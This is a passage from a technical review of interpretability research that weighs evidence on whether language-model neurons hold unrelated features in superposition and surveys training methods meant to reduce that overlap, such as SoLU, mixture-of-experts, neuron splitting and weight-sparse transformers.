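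This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, but it doesn't quite settle whether the car feature is in superposition. The two-condition definition requires only that some readout can recover the feature, whether or not the network contains such a readout. But if the network never uses the feature, the example is no longer evidence that mixing cars with dogs saves neurons.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, which other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, while keeping the model size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons in the retrained network are easy to interpret. He attributes the earlier difficulty to a design that made later layers "overflow" and to weak tools for studying them.

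The last layer is a fairly easy case, because it has about a thousand neurons to distinguish a thousand classes of image. Cammarata's smaller networks are more informative. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. If that holds up, it contradicts a central prediction of superposition, that a shortage of neurons should make unrelated sparse features share neurons.

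He also retrained the original architecture and tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret. During training, they seemed to start responding to concepts related to the ones they already responded to, rather than to arbitrary ones. But judging whether concepts are related is subjective, and a person who expects a connection can often find one.

Some older evidence from the same network points the other way. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers, with up to eight times as many latents as dimensions, and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. This could mean that the neurons share unrelated features. But the study focused partly on curve detectors, and curves vary continuously in orientation. A sparse autoencoder can split a continuous property into any number of latents, so extra latents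 don't have to be extra features.

### Circuits made of neurons

The first strong 2026 result for language models came from circuit tracing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement. After "The parents" the model should predict "are", and after "The parent" it should predict "is". The method works as follows:

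1. **Score the neurons.** A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two sentences, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the gap between the scores of the two verbs.
2. **Keep the best ones.** The researchers keep the neurons with the highest scores and replace the activations of all the others with their averages.
3. **Test the circuit.** A circuit is faithful if the gap between the verbs stays as large as in the full model. It is complete if the gap disappears when they replace the circuit's own neurons instead.

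About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. A circuit of these neurons is about as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents. Because neurons are part of the model itself, using them also adds no reconstruction error.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured the output that an MLP block writes to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues measured the hidden layer, which has one, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with a better scoring method, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when it estimates each neuron's effect.

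In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

These results show that neurons are useful units for tracing a behaviour, but not that each neuron contributes to only one behaviour. The network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons under fourth-power error also had a sparse circuit for each function, even though the functions shared neurons heavily. Detecting such sharing in Llama would require tracing many unrelated tasks and checking how often the same neurons appear.

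### Does each neuron have one main job?

Cammarata's essay makes a broader claim about whole language models. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% do two related things, and he can't yet explain another 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

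A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A neuron in recent language models computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth variant of the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately can hide superposition. Two features that share one dimension as +1 and −1 are the simplest case of superposition, and such pairs can also form by chance when a layer has many neurons. If a neuron responds to the Titanic when positive and to tax law when negative, it counts as two clean poles. A layer made entirely of such neurons would score 100%, even though it stored twice as many features as it had neurons. Counting poles is therefore a poor way to count shared neurons, though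 it makes sense for someone who wants to read the neurons, since the sign shows which feature is active.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron branches out from what it already detects. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

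The 90% also depends on several decisions about what to count:

- **Weak activations.** A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including weaker activations adds more such offshoots, and Cammarata says that the estimate changes with the threshold.
- **What counts as one thing.** Closely related idioms in two languages could be one job or two.
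- **Direction.** The same neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the labelling tool looked only at earlier text. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

The last example shows that tools can make neurons look messier than they are, but they can just as easily make neurons look cleaner. Suppose that one in 200 of a neuron's strong activations comes from a second, unrelated feature. A person or model that reads 100 of the strong activations at random has a 61% chance of missing the second feature entirely, and a list of only the very strongest activations could be even less representative. These misses matter because superposition theory predicts that rare features are the ones that share neurons.

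Cammarata warns against treating the number as precise. In the small sets he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. Between the 2023 results and the 90% figure, the model changed, the tools improved and the criterion became more lenient, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from each. He says even the old 1.7% came from the most generous measure then in use, but explaining half of the variance is a much stricter requirement than having one main job.

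### What the strong activations do

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

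They then traced what drives each neuron and what its output does later in the model. They grouped these small circuits into modes, each a distinct way the neuron works. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had more, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

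Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace strong activations with values simulated from the description | recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens |

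The second and third tests are more impressive because a vague description would probably fail them. Telling a neuron's passages from random text is easier. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and using its description to classify passages gives the right answer for 95% of both kinds, then the neuron would fire strongly in only about 2% of the ordinary passages selected this way.

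Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as baselines. This control is important because a description can fit a random direction, or even a random network, surprisingly well. But beating random directions is weak evidence about whether a neuron stores unrelated features. A random direction in the hidden layer mixes all of its neurons, so even a neuron that responds to ten unrelated features should be easier to describe than a random direction.

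Being able to remove most activations is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the layer that computes all pairs of 1,000 features with 10,000 neurons, only 1% of the neurons fire when two features are on. Removing the other 99% would have no effect, yet each neuron connects to about 100 features and helps compute nearly 5,000 different ANDs. We should expect sparse activity both from neurons with one function and from neurons that share sparse features. A short, accurate description of a neuron is better evidence that it has one function, because the neurons in this layer have no short description.

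### Do the numbers hold in other models?

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published pseudonymously by inneratom-ai (2026), was the first detailed reply and tested how far the sparsity result generalises. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured the smallest share of neurons that each model could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

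In every family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed per token increased:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
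| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's 7.8% also excludes the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, so the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when those in the shared expert are counted. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to keep the loss within the same limit.

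A rise of 2.9% isn't trivial either, because a 3% difference in loss between the largest nGPT model and its standard counterpart corresponded to roughly a twofold difference in training tokens.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. An expert for computer code mostly receives code, so its neurons will seem to respond only to code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not tried this on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may differ.

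The reply's evidence doesn't fully support its title. A larger model may need more neurons simply because it does more on each token, so needing more doesn't show that the neurons mix unrelated features. Still, an explanation with 286,000 parts is hard to use even if every part is clear. No study by inneratom-ai has yet tested the 90% claim directly.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. If the aim is to anticipate dangerous behaviour, descriptions have to work on unfamiliar inputs as well as ordinary ones. The post suggests testing them on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour. A shared neuron could look clean on ordinary text if the second feature hardly ever occurs there.

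### What neurons add to the model's output

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs, but it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at this output instead of only at the inputs that activate a neuron.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pushes the model's output toward "John" when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. In terms of its output, the neuron has one function that is useful in both contexts, but a list of the texts that activate it would suggest two unrelated functions. An automated description of its activations doesn't mention John at all.

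A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, so most of the apparent mixing seems to be in what activates a neuron, not in what it contributes. This is probably the most direct evidence against heavy sharing. In the 50-neuron network, each neuron fed the outputs of 10 to 12 unrelated functions, so nearly every activation pushed several wrong outputs along with the right one. If Llama's neurons worked this way, unrelated concepts should have appeared together far more often.

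The researchers interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, so the result still depends on how well that tool reads them. It could miss a second concept that is weak, or one that affects later computation without corresponding to a recognisable word. And a neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts has to detect both, so it still responds to a mixture of features in its input.

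Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They then tried to make the model get facts wrong. They usually had to change many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. At spotting harmful text, neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but classifiers that had learned from labelled examples usually did better still. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons are therefore a low-compute alternative to trained dictionaries, whether or not some of them store several unrelated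 features.

### A packed stream with clean neurons

Linda Linsefors, an independent researcher who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). Her claim is about well-trained models close to full capacity, since compression is unnecessary anywhere in a model with spare capacity. She gives four reasons of varying strength.

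**Sharing neurons as well would cause too much interference.** A rough calculation shows why this could matter. In a stream of width 4,096 with 100 active features, each read has a typical interference of about 0.16. With a threshold of 1/2, a neuron that should be off fires by mistake about 0.07% of the time. If shared neurons added an equal amount of independent noise, that rate would rise to about 1.2%, about 17 times as high.

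The toy models partly support her view. Bhagat and colleagues traced one apparent case of computation in superposition to an accidental mixing of the inputs, and similar networks trained with squared error didn't share neurons either. A language model's loss is roughly quadratic for small errors in its output scores, which suggests it may also discourage sharing.

But interference doesn't make sharing impossible. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks shared neurons when trained with squared error. A ReLU on each output removed small errors, and later layers of a transformer might do the same. *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* describes how one large MLP could run many small circuits at once. That construction assumes that each circuit tolerates some noise when it is inactive, so whether it applies to real networks depends on how much noise their circuits can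 tolerate.

The residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. Llama 3.1 8B has about 112 MLP neurons, counted across all its layers, for every dimension of its stream. But the MLP layers may need compression too. If a layer could usefully compute a million features, its 14,336 neurons would be too few for each feature to have its own.

Error correction is probably not worth the extra layers it needs in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, since a network could otherwise use those layers to compute something. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for such correction by changing activations in the residual stream. Theory predicts that a network computing in superposition should respond differently to changes along feature directions than to changes along generic ones. They found that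 language models are robust to small changes, and they interpret their results as evidence for feature-specific correction.

If they are right, models do spend resources on some error correction, which weakens Linsefors's third reason. But this doesn't show that unrelated features share neurons. Neurons that each handle one feature would also need thresholds to filter out interference from a residual stream that holds many features, so we should expect some error correction on Linsefors's view too.

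**VPD finds fewer active parts than there are neurons.** *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, including Linsefors, introduces VPD, a method for splitting up a model's weights. Each part, or subcomponent, of an MLP layer is supposed to carry out one operation. If a layer needs fewer operations than it has neurons, those operations have little need to share neurons.

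The strength of this reason depends on how well the method finds every operation. A method that favours few parts can miss rare operations or merge similar ones. It could also count two features as one part when they share a dimension with opposite signs, since a single weight can serve both. This reason is therefore suggestive, but it most needs confirmation by a different method.

### How can a model know more facts than it has neurons?

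A common objection is that language models seem to store far more facts than they have neurons, so different facts must share neurons. Linsefors discusses this objection, and recent work on storing facts helps answer part of it.

*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building an MLP that stores a chosen list of facts without training. To store F facts, the MLP needs a number of weights proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate, and it works inside transformer blocks. The number of weights, rather than the number of neurons, therefore limits how many facts the MLP can store.

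Specifying one of a million possible answers takes about 20 bits, so storing a million such facts takes about 20 million bits. One MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 176 million weights, which is plenty for a million facts, but only 14,336 neurons, or about one for every 70 facts.

Each neuron must then help with many facts. Whether this is superposition depends on what we call a feature. If every fact is a separate feature, a layer that stores more facts than it has neurons must use superposition. But facts can also share neurons because they have something in common. The "John" neuron helps with every fact whose answer is John, and combinations of a few such neurons could identify a huge number of answers. Each neuron would then represent one feature, and each fact would be a combination of features. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons behind a fact mostly represent related concepts, which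 fits this second account better. The construction by Garcia and colleagues proves that an MLP can store facts efficiently, but it doesn't show that trained models organise them in the same way.

### A task that may not need superposition

Superposition theory also predicts that a network should not use superposition when it has few features to represent. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for superposition in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series such as weather and electricity use. A version with one layer and a residual stream of only 16 to 128 dimensions did about as well as deeper published versions on most of eight standard benchmarks.

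Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP neurons, with dictionaries from half to four times as large as the layer, and replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstructions. If many features were packed into the same neurons, a large dictionary should have preserved the forecasts much better than a small one. The average difference in forecasting error between the smallest and largest dictionaries was only 0.214%. Multiplying the ten most active latents by five, one at a time, also changed the forecasts very little.

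The first result is decent evidence that the forecasts depend on few features. The evidence about unused latents is less consistent. More than 60% of the largest dictionary's latents were inactive in some tests on road traffic data, but on most datasets over 95% were active. Yıldırım argues that the active ones don't matter for the forecasts, which is plausible because dictionary size made little difference. Still, sparse autoencoders can miss features, and each configuration was trained only once.

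For language models, the study is mainly useful as a control. It shows that a transformer can do well on a simple task without obvious superposition, as both sides would expect. Language has many more rare features than that task, so the result is weak evidence about whether Qwen or Llama stores unrelated features in the same neurons.

### Would clean neurons make the residual stream clean?

If every neuron represented a single concept, the case for superposition in the residual stream would be even stronger. If Llama's 460,000 neurons represent even 10,000 different concepts and write each one to the stream in a recoverable form, the stream has more features than its 4,096 dimensions. The output layer also has more directions than the stream has dimensions, one for each token in a large vocabulary, so those directions must overlap too.

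Most difficulties with tracing circuits would therefore remain. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* assumes that neurons are polysemantic, but adds that even a perfect set of features would have to interact through a narrow residual stream. Llama's neurons have about 100 billion virtual weights between earlier and later layers, and many of these would be interference. If each neuron represented a single feature, researchers could avoid training a dictionary for the MLP layers and the reconstruction errors it introduces, but they would still have to work out which connections matter.

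These results also don't apply to attention heads, because the heads read from the residual stream and write to it but have no hidden layer of neurons like the one in an MLP block.

### Which observations would separate the two views?

The two views agree on a lot. Both allow some polysemantic neurons, sparse activity and a packed residual stream. They disagree about why features share a neuron, and this leads to different predictions:

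| Observation | If neurons mostly have one job | If layers share neurons among unrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| Train again from a different random start | similar concepts share a neuron each time | different concepts share a neuron each time |
| Train a smaller network | neurons cover broader concepts | neurons cover more unrelated concepts |
| Trace a neuron's output for each thing that activates it | one effect, useful in several contexts | several effects, with other neurons cancelling the wrong ones |
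| Activate two things that share a neuron at the same time | no unusual errors | more errors, because the cancellation fails |
| Look at rarer features | about as much sharing as for common ones | more sharing than for common ones |

Retraining the network from different initial weights would be especially informative because it avoids most arguments about what counts as related. If there are many equally good ways to pack unrelated features into neurons, different training runs should produce different combinations. If a neuron combines the Titanic with steam engines in every run, it probably does so because the two are related. But correlations in the data can also make packed features share neurons in the same way across runs, so the test would work best on concepts that rarely occur together.

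So far, the evidence on smaller networks comes mainly from Cammarata's image models, and that on outputs from Shone and Dunlap. Both favour the view that neurons have one job. The other three tests need language models in which researchers can control the starting values, the combinations of features or the rarity of features.

The labels should also come from people or models that don't know which answer would support which view. Goodfire's researchers have an interest in showing that their approach works, and Linsefors helped develop the method behind her fourth reason. But Cammarata is arguing against his own earlier work, and Shone and Dunlap reached similar conclusions in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which did much to popularise superposition. A fair comparison would mix neurons, random directions and artificial neurons that combine two known features, and ask the labellers to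 find the combinations. If they missed most of the artificial combinations, a 90% rate of clean neurons would be very weak evidence that the neurons really are clean.

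## Can a model be trained to have less superposition?

A model can have less superposition because it represents fewer features or because it has more room for them. Representing fewer features is easy but rarely useful. Strong weight decay does this in toy models by eliminating rare features, and robust training can do it by dropping weak ones. Researchers who want interpretable models instead try to change the conditions that lead features to overlap, an approach that Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. This produces neurons that are easier to understand, but the methods that need little extra compute seem to leave much of the overlap in place, and the most thorough one needs at least a hundred times as much compute.

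### A different activation function

An early attempt came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP blocks with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x),

where x lists the inputs to all the neurons in the block. The softmax gives each neuron a share of a fixed total, so strongly activated neurons suppress weaker ones. A feature therefore keeps more of its strength if it has one neuron to itself than if several neurons represent it together. Here is an example with eight neurons:

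| Input | Length before | Length after SoLU | Length after SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.03 | 2.83 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.37 | 2.83 |

On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like standard models that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function made SoLU models with up to 50 billion parameters perform like standard models within 5% of their size.

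To measure interpretability, the researchers spent a minute or two per neuron reading the texts that activated it most strongly, without knowing which model it came from. A neuron passed if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share that passed rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in samples of 60.

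The last column of the table shows that a spread-out feature can return to full size after SoLU has shrunk it, because LayerNorm rescales the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition survives in this way, hidden in small activations that people miss when they read only the strongest ones. This recovery works best when no single neuron dominates, because LayerNorm doesn't restore weak activations relative to strong ones.

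They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active, especially if the model's designers have optimised for clean strong activations.

### Making idle neurons cheaper

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, because they need not use compute on idle neurons. In an ordinary MLP block, every neuron runs on every token, so a neuron dedicated to a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 is needed in only one of every 10,000 runs. If the neuron also represents other rare features, more of its runs are useful.

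Suppose the dedicated neuron belongs to an expert that runs on one token in 64, and the router always chooses that expert when the feature occurs. The neuron then runs only about 156 times for each time it is needed. This argument assumes that the scarce resource is compute rather than memory, because an idle neuron still takes up memory.

Two studies come close to testing the prediction directly. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) compared toy autoencoders with and without experts on artificial data. Those with experts were consistently more monosemantic (fewer features shared a dimension) at a comparable loss. Their experts specialised in coherent groups of features if the starting weights favoured it.

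*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested language models with probes that could read only a limited number of neurons. If a concept has its own neuron, a probe that reads one neuron should do about as well as a probe that reads many. This was often true in mixture-of-experts models, but single-neuron probes did much worse in dense models.

Both results fit the prediction, but the language model result has other possible explanations. Mixture-of-experts models usually have more neurons in total, which makes it more likely that a neuron happens to match a given concept. Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. And a neuron that detects one concept well could still respond to a rare concept that the test didn't include.

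### More neurons with the same number of weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, reduced sharing by splitting neurons:

1. They trained an ordinary network until it had nearly finished learning.
2. They replaced each neuron with α smaller ones and divided its input weights among them, so that no two of the smaller neurons read the same input.
3. They copied the output weights, then deleted the smallest weights until the network had as many nonzero ones as before.
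4. They continued training, and gave the original network the same amount of extra training.

Suppose each feature depends on a separate set of k inputs, and two features collide when one neuron receives all the inputs of both. If each neuron is split into α smaller ones that each keep a random 1/α of its inputs, the probability that a given smaller neuron keeps all 2k inputs of a colliding pair is about 1/α^(2k). Since there are α times as many neurons, the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of α^(2k−1). For features with four inputs, splitting each neuron in two reduces expected collisions 128-fold.

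In one test, a network with eight neurons had to report whether every input was on in at least one of eight groups of four. It was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised its accuracy to 88.7%, and splitting the neurons in a way that kept each group together raised it to 99.4%.

Random splitting probably did worse because it also breaks up the groups. If each small neuron reads a random half of the 32 inputs, about 43% of the groups have no neuron that reads all four of their inputs.

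On image classification, random splits did about as well as splits based on estimated features. Kong and colleagues conclude that reducing collisions matters more than assigning features precisely. But they think their method probably failed to find the true features in the images, so it's hard to tell how much a correct assignment would have helped. The test with known groups suggests correct assignment can matter a lot.

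The gains were largest for networks with few neurons. In a classifier with 32 neurons, splitting each neuron into four helped about as much as using 1.2 times as many weights. Adding the same number of small neurons without keeping their inputs separate generally helped less, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more neurons. The experiments used small networks, none of them transformers.

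### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while keeping as few as one weight in 1,000 nonzero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. They still computed gradients for all the weights, so a weight set to zero could become nonzero again. They also limited activations, usually allowing only a quarter of the values at each point in the model to be nonzero.

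Making the weights sparse changes the residual stream as well as the neurons. Suppose one neuron writes to four of the stream's 2,048 coordinates and a later neuron reads from four, all chosen at random. The two share a coordinate less than 1% of the time, so over 99% of the virtual weights between such neurons are exactly zero, whereas almost none are in an ordinary transformer. Spreading a feature over many coordinates would also require many connections, and the model has few. Gao and colleagues found that activations in the stream became sparser as the weights did.

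They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss below a target. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

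Other circuits were harder to isolate. The six main components of a circuit that tracks nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers could still use this description to predict a mistake. The circuit averages over the whole text instead of counting brackets, so a long list dilutes the signal and the model closes too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

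Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved its loss and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some nodes still serve several functions, especially on complex tasks. They suggest that a little superposition might be fundamentally useful, or that much wider models might remove it.

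### Do the small circuits describe the model?

A small circuit is only useful if it reflects how the model works. Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third.

But the circuits often worked differently from the full model. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" and has to choose the pronoun for the first person. The examples used to find the circuit always had two people of different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. Drori searched for the circuit 100 times, and many of the 77 successful searches found this shortcut. The shortcut fails when both people have the same gender, but the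 full model was still right 81% of the time in those cases.

The search even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun. Drori attributes this to the search method rather than to sparse training. The sixteenfold difference is probably still meaningful, because Gao and colleagues used the same method on dense models, but it is weaker evidence than it first seems.

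Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by testing one weight at a time. They removed a weight and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

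In Drori's sparse model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed on new text, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% passed. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights more specialised. Most nonzero weights still failed, perhaps partly because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning.

### Less overlap, or overlap somewhere else?

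A simpler method is to make only the activations sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones pass on their values. The rest output exactly zero, so small activations can't carry features as they can with SoLU.

Descriptions of the neurons predicted with 87% accuracy whether they were active. An ordinary model with the same loss and 1,024 neurons per layer scored 61%, and one with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 67%. The improvement therefore came mostly from limiting activity rather than adding neurons.

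But all 8,192 neurons write to a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. If their output vectors have equal length, each neuron's squared overlaps with the others must sum to at least (8,192 − 256)/256 = 31 on average. For the ordinary model, with 1,024 neurons, the minimum is 3. The model with more interpretable neurons therefore has a higher minimum overlap in its stream. It also has 67 million virtual weights between the neurons of any two layers, compared with one million in the ordinary model.

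More overlap can come with less interference while the model is running, because interference also depends on how many neurons are active at once. Eight active neurons of equal strength with random output directions would typically disturb a readout by √(8/256), or 0.18, while a hundred would disturb it by 0.63. So limiting activity could help the model even though it gives researchers more accidental connections to sort through.

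Mixture-of-experts models raise the same issue, because they add neurons that all write to one residual stream. A higher interpretability score for neurons is therefore poor evidence that a model has less superposition overall. Weight-sparse training is the strongest candidate for reducing superposition, because it also restricts how neurons use the stream. However, circuit size and the share of interpretable weights don't directly measure how much the features overlap.

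### Can superposition be designed away?

One could argue that superposition is a side effect of architectures that permit it, and that better architectures would avoid it with little downside. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 supports this for neurons, since changes to the architecture made its last layer easy to interpret without making the model larger. The toy mixture-of-experts models also became more monosemantic without an increase in loss.

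Models performed worse with SoLU alone, which suggests that mixing features is useful, since discouraging it should otherwise have done no harm. Elhage and colleagues counted their results as moderate evidence for superposition. But SoLU may also have made the models harder to train, and they originally added LayerNorm for that reason.

To test what happens when features have to share neurons, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their layers with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. For one neuron in the smaller layer, the four strongest influences concerned body parts, verbs after "they", the words that follow "together", and expressions of time.

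Compression can therefore produce mixed neurons when the features are learned from real text. But the features were fixed in advance, and the smaller layer was trained to reproduce them. An ordinary model with 1,024 neurons per layer reached the same loss when trained directly on the stories, and its neurons might be organised quite differently.

Training can probably reduce superposition in neurons, but reducing it in the residual stream is harder. How much features share neurons depends on which resources the architecture limits. If the number of weights is fixed, as in the experiments by Kong and colleagues, adding neurons and sharing them less can even improve performance. But if a model uses 100,000 features and its residual stream has 4,000 dimensions, no activation function can put all the features' directions at right angles. The stream would have to be 25 times as wide, and the computation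 required would then depend on whether the hardware can skip the zeros.

### Is it cheaper to analyse an ordinary model?

For now, analysing an ordinary model after training takes much less compute than training a weight-sparse one. Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters, 25 layers and a residual stream of width 2,000, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, training took 2.4 × 10²² operations. Training a sparse autoencoder with 64,000 latents for every layer, on 500 million tokens, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.1% of the model's training compute. With 16 million latents per layer, it would take about 20%, still far below the hundredfold increase for weight-sparse training.

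| Approach | Extra cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | less than 1% more training time | features in small activations |
| Eight active neurons out of 8,192 | 8 times the MLP weights and about 4 times the multiplications | overlap in the stream |
| Weight-sparse training | 100–1,000 times the compute for training and use | most weights still lack a simple explanation |
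| Sparse autoencoders | about 0.1% of training compute in the example | missed features and reconstruction errors |
| Reading an ordinary model's neurons | no extra training | mixed neurons and overlap in the stream |

The second row compares models with the same loss. The sparse model must compute all 8,192 activations before selecting the top eight, but it can skip the output weights of the rest.

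Reading neurons directly is an attractive alternative, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be about as sparse as those made of autoencoder latents. Developers can also modify a trained model. Barez and colleagues report that Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head attends to fewer tokens. This made the model's circuits easier to trace and hardly changed its performance, but it doesn't target overlap between features.

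Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary dense models instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Training a sparse model only on texts related to deception or refusal might keep the required compute manageable.

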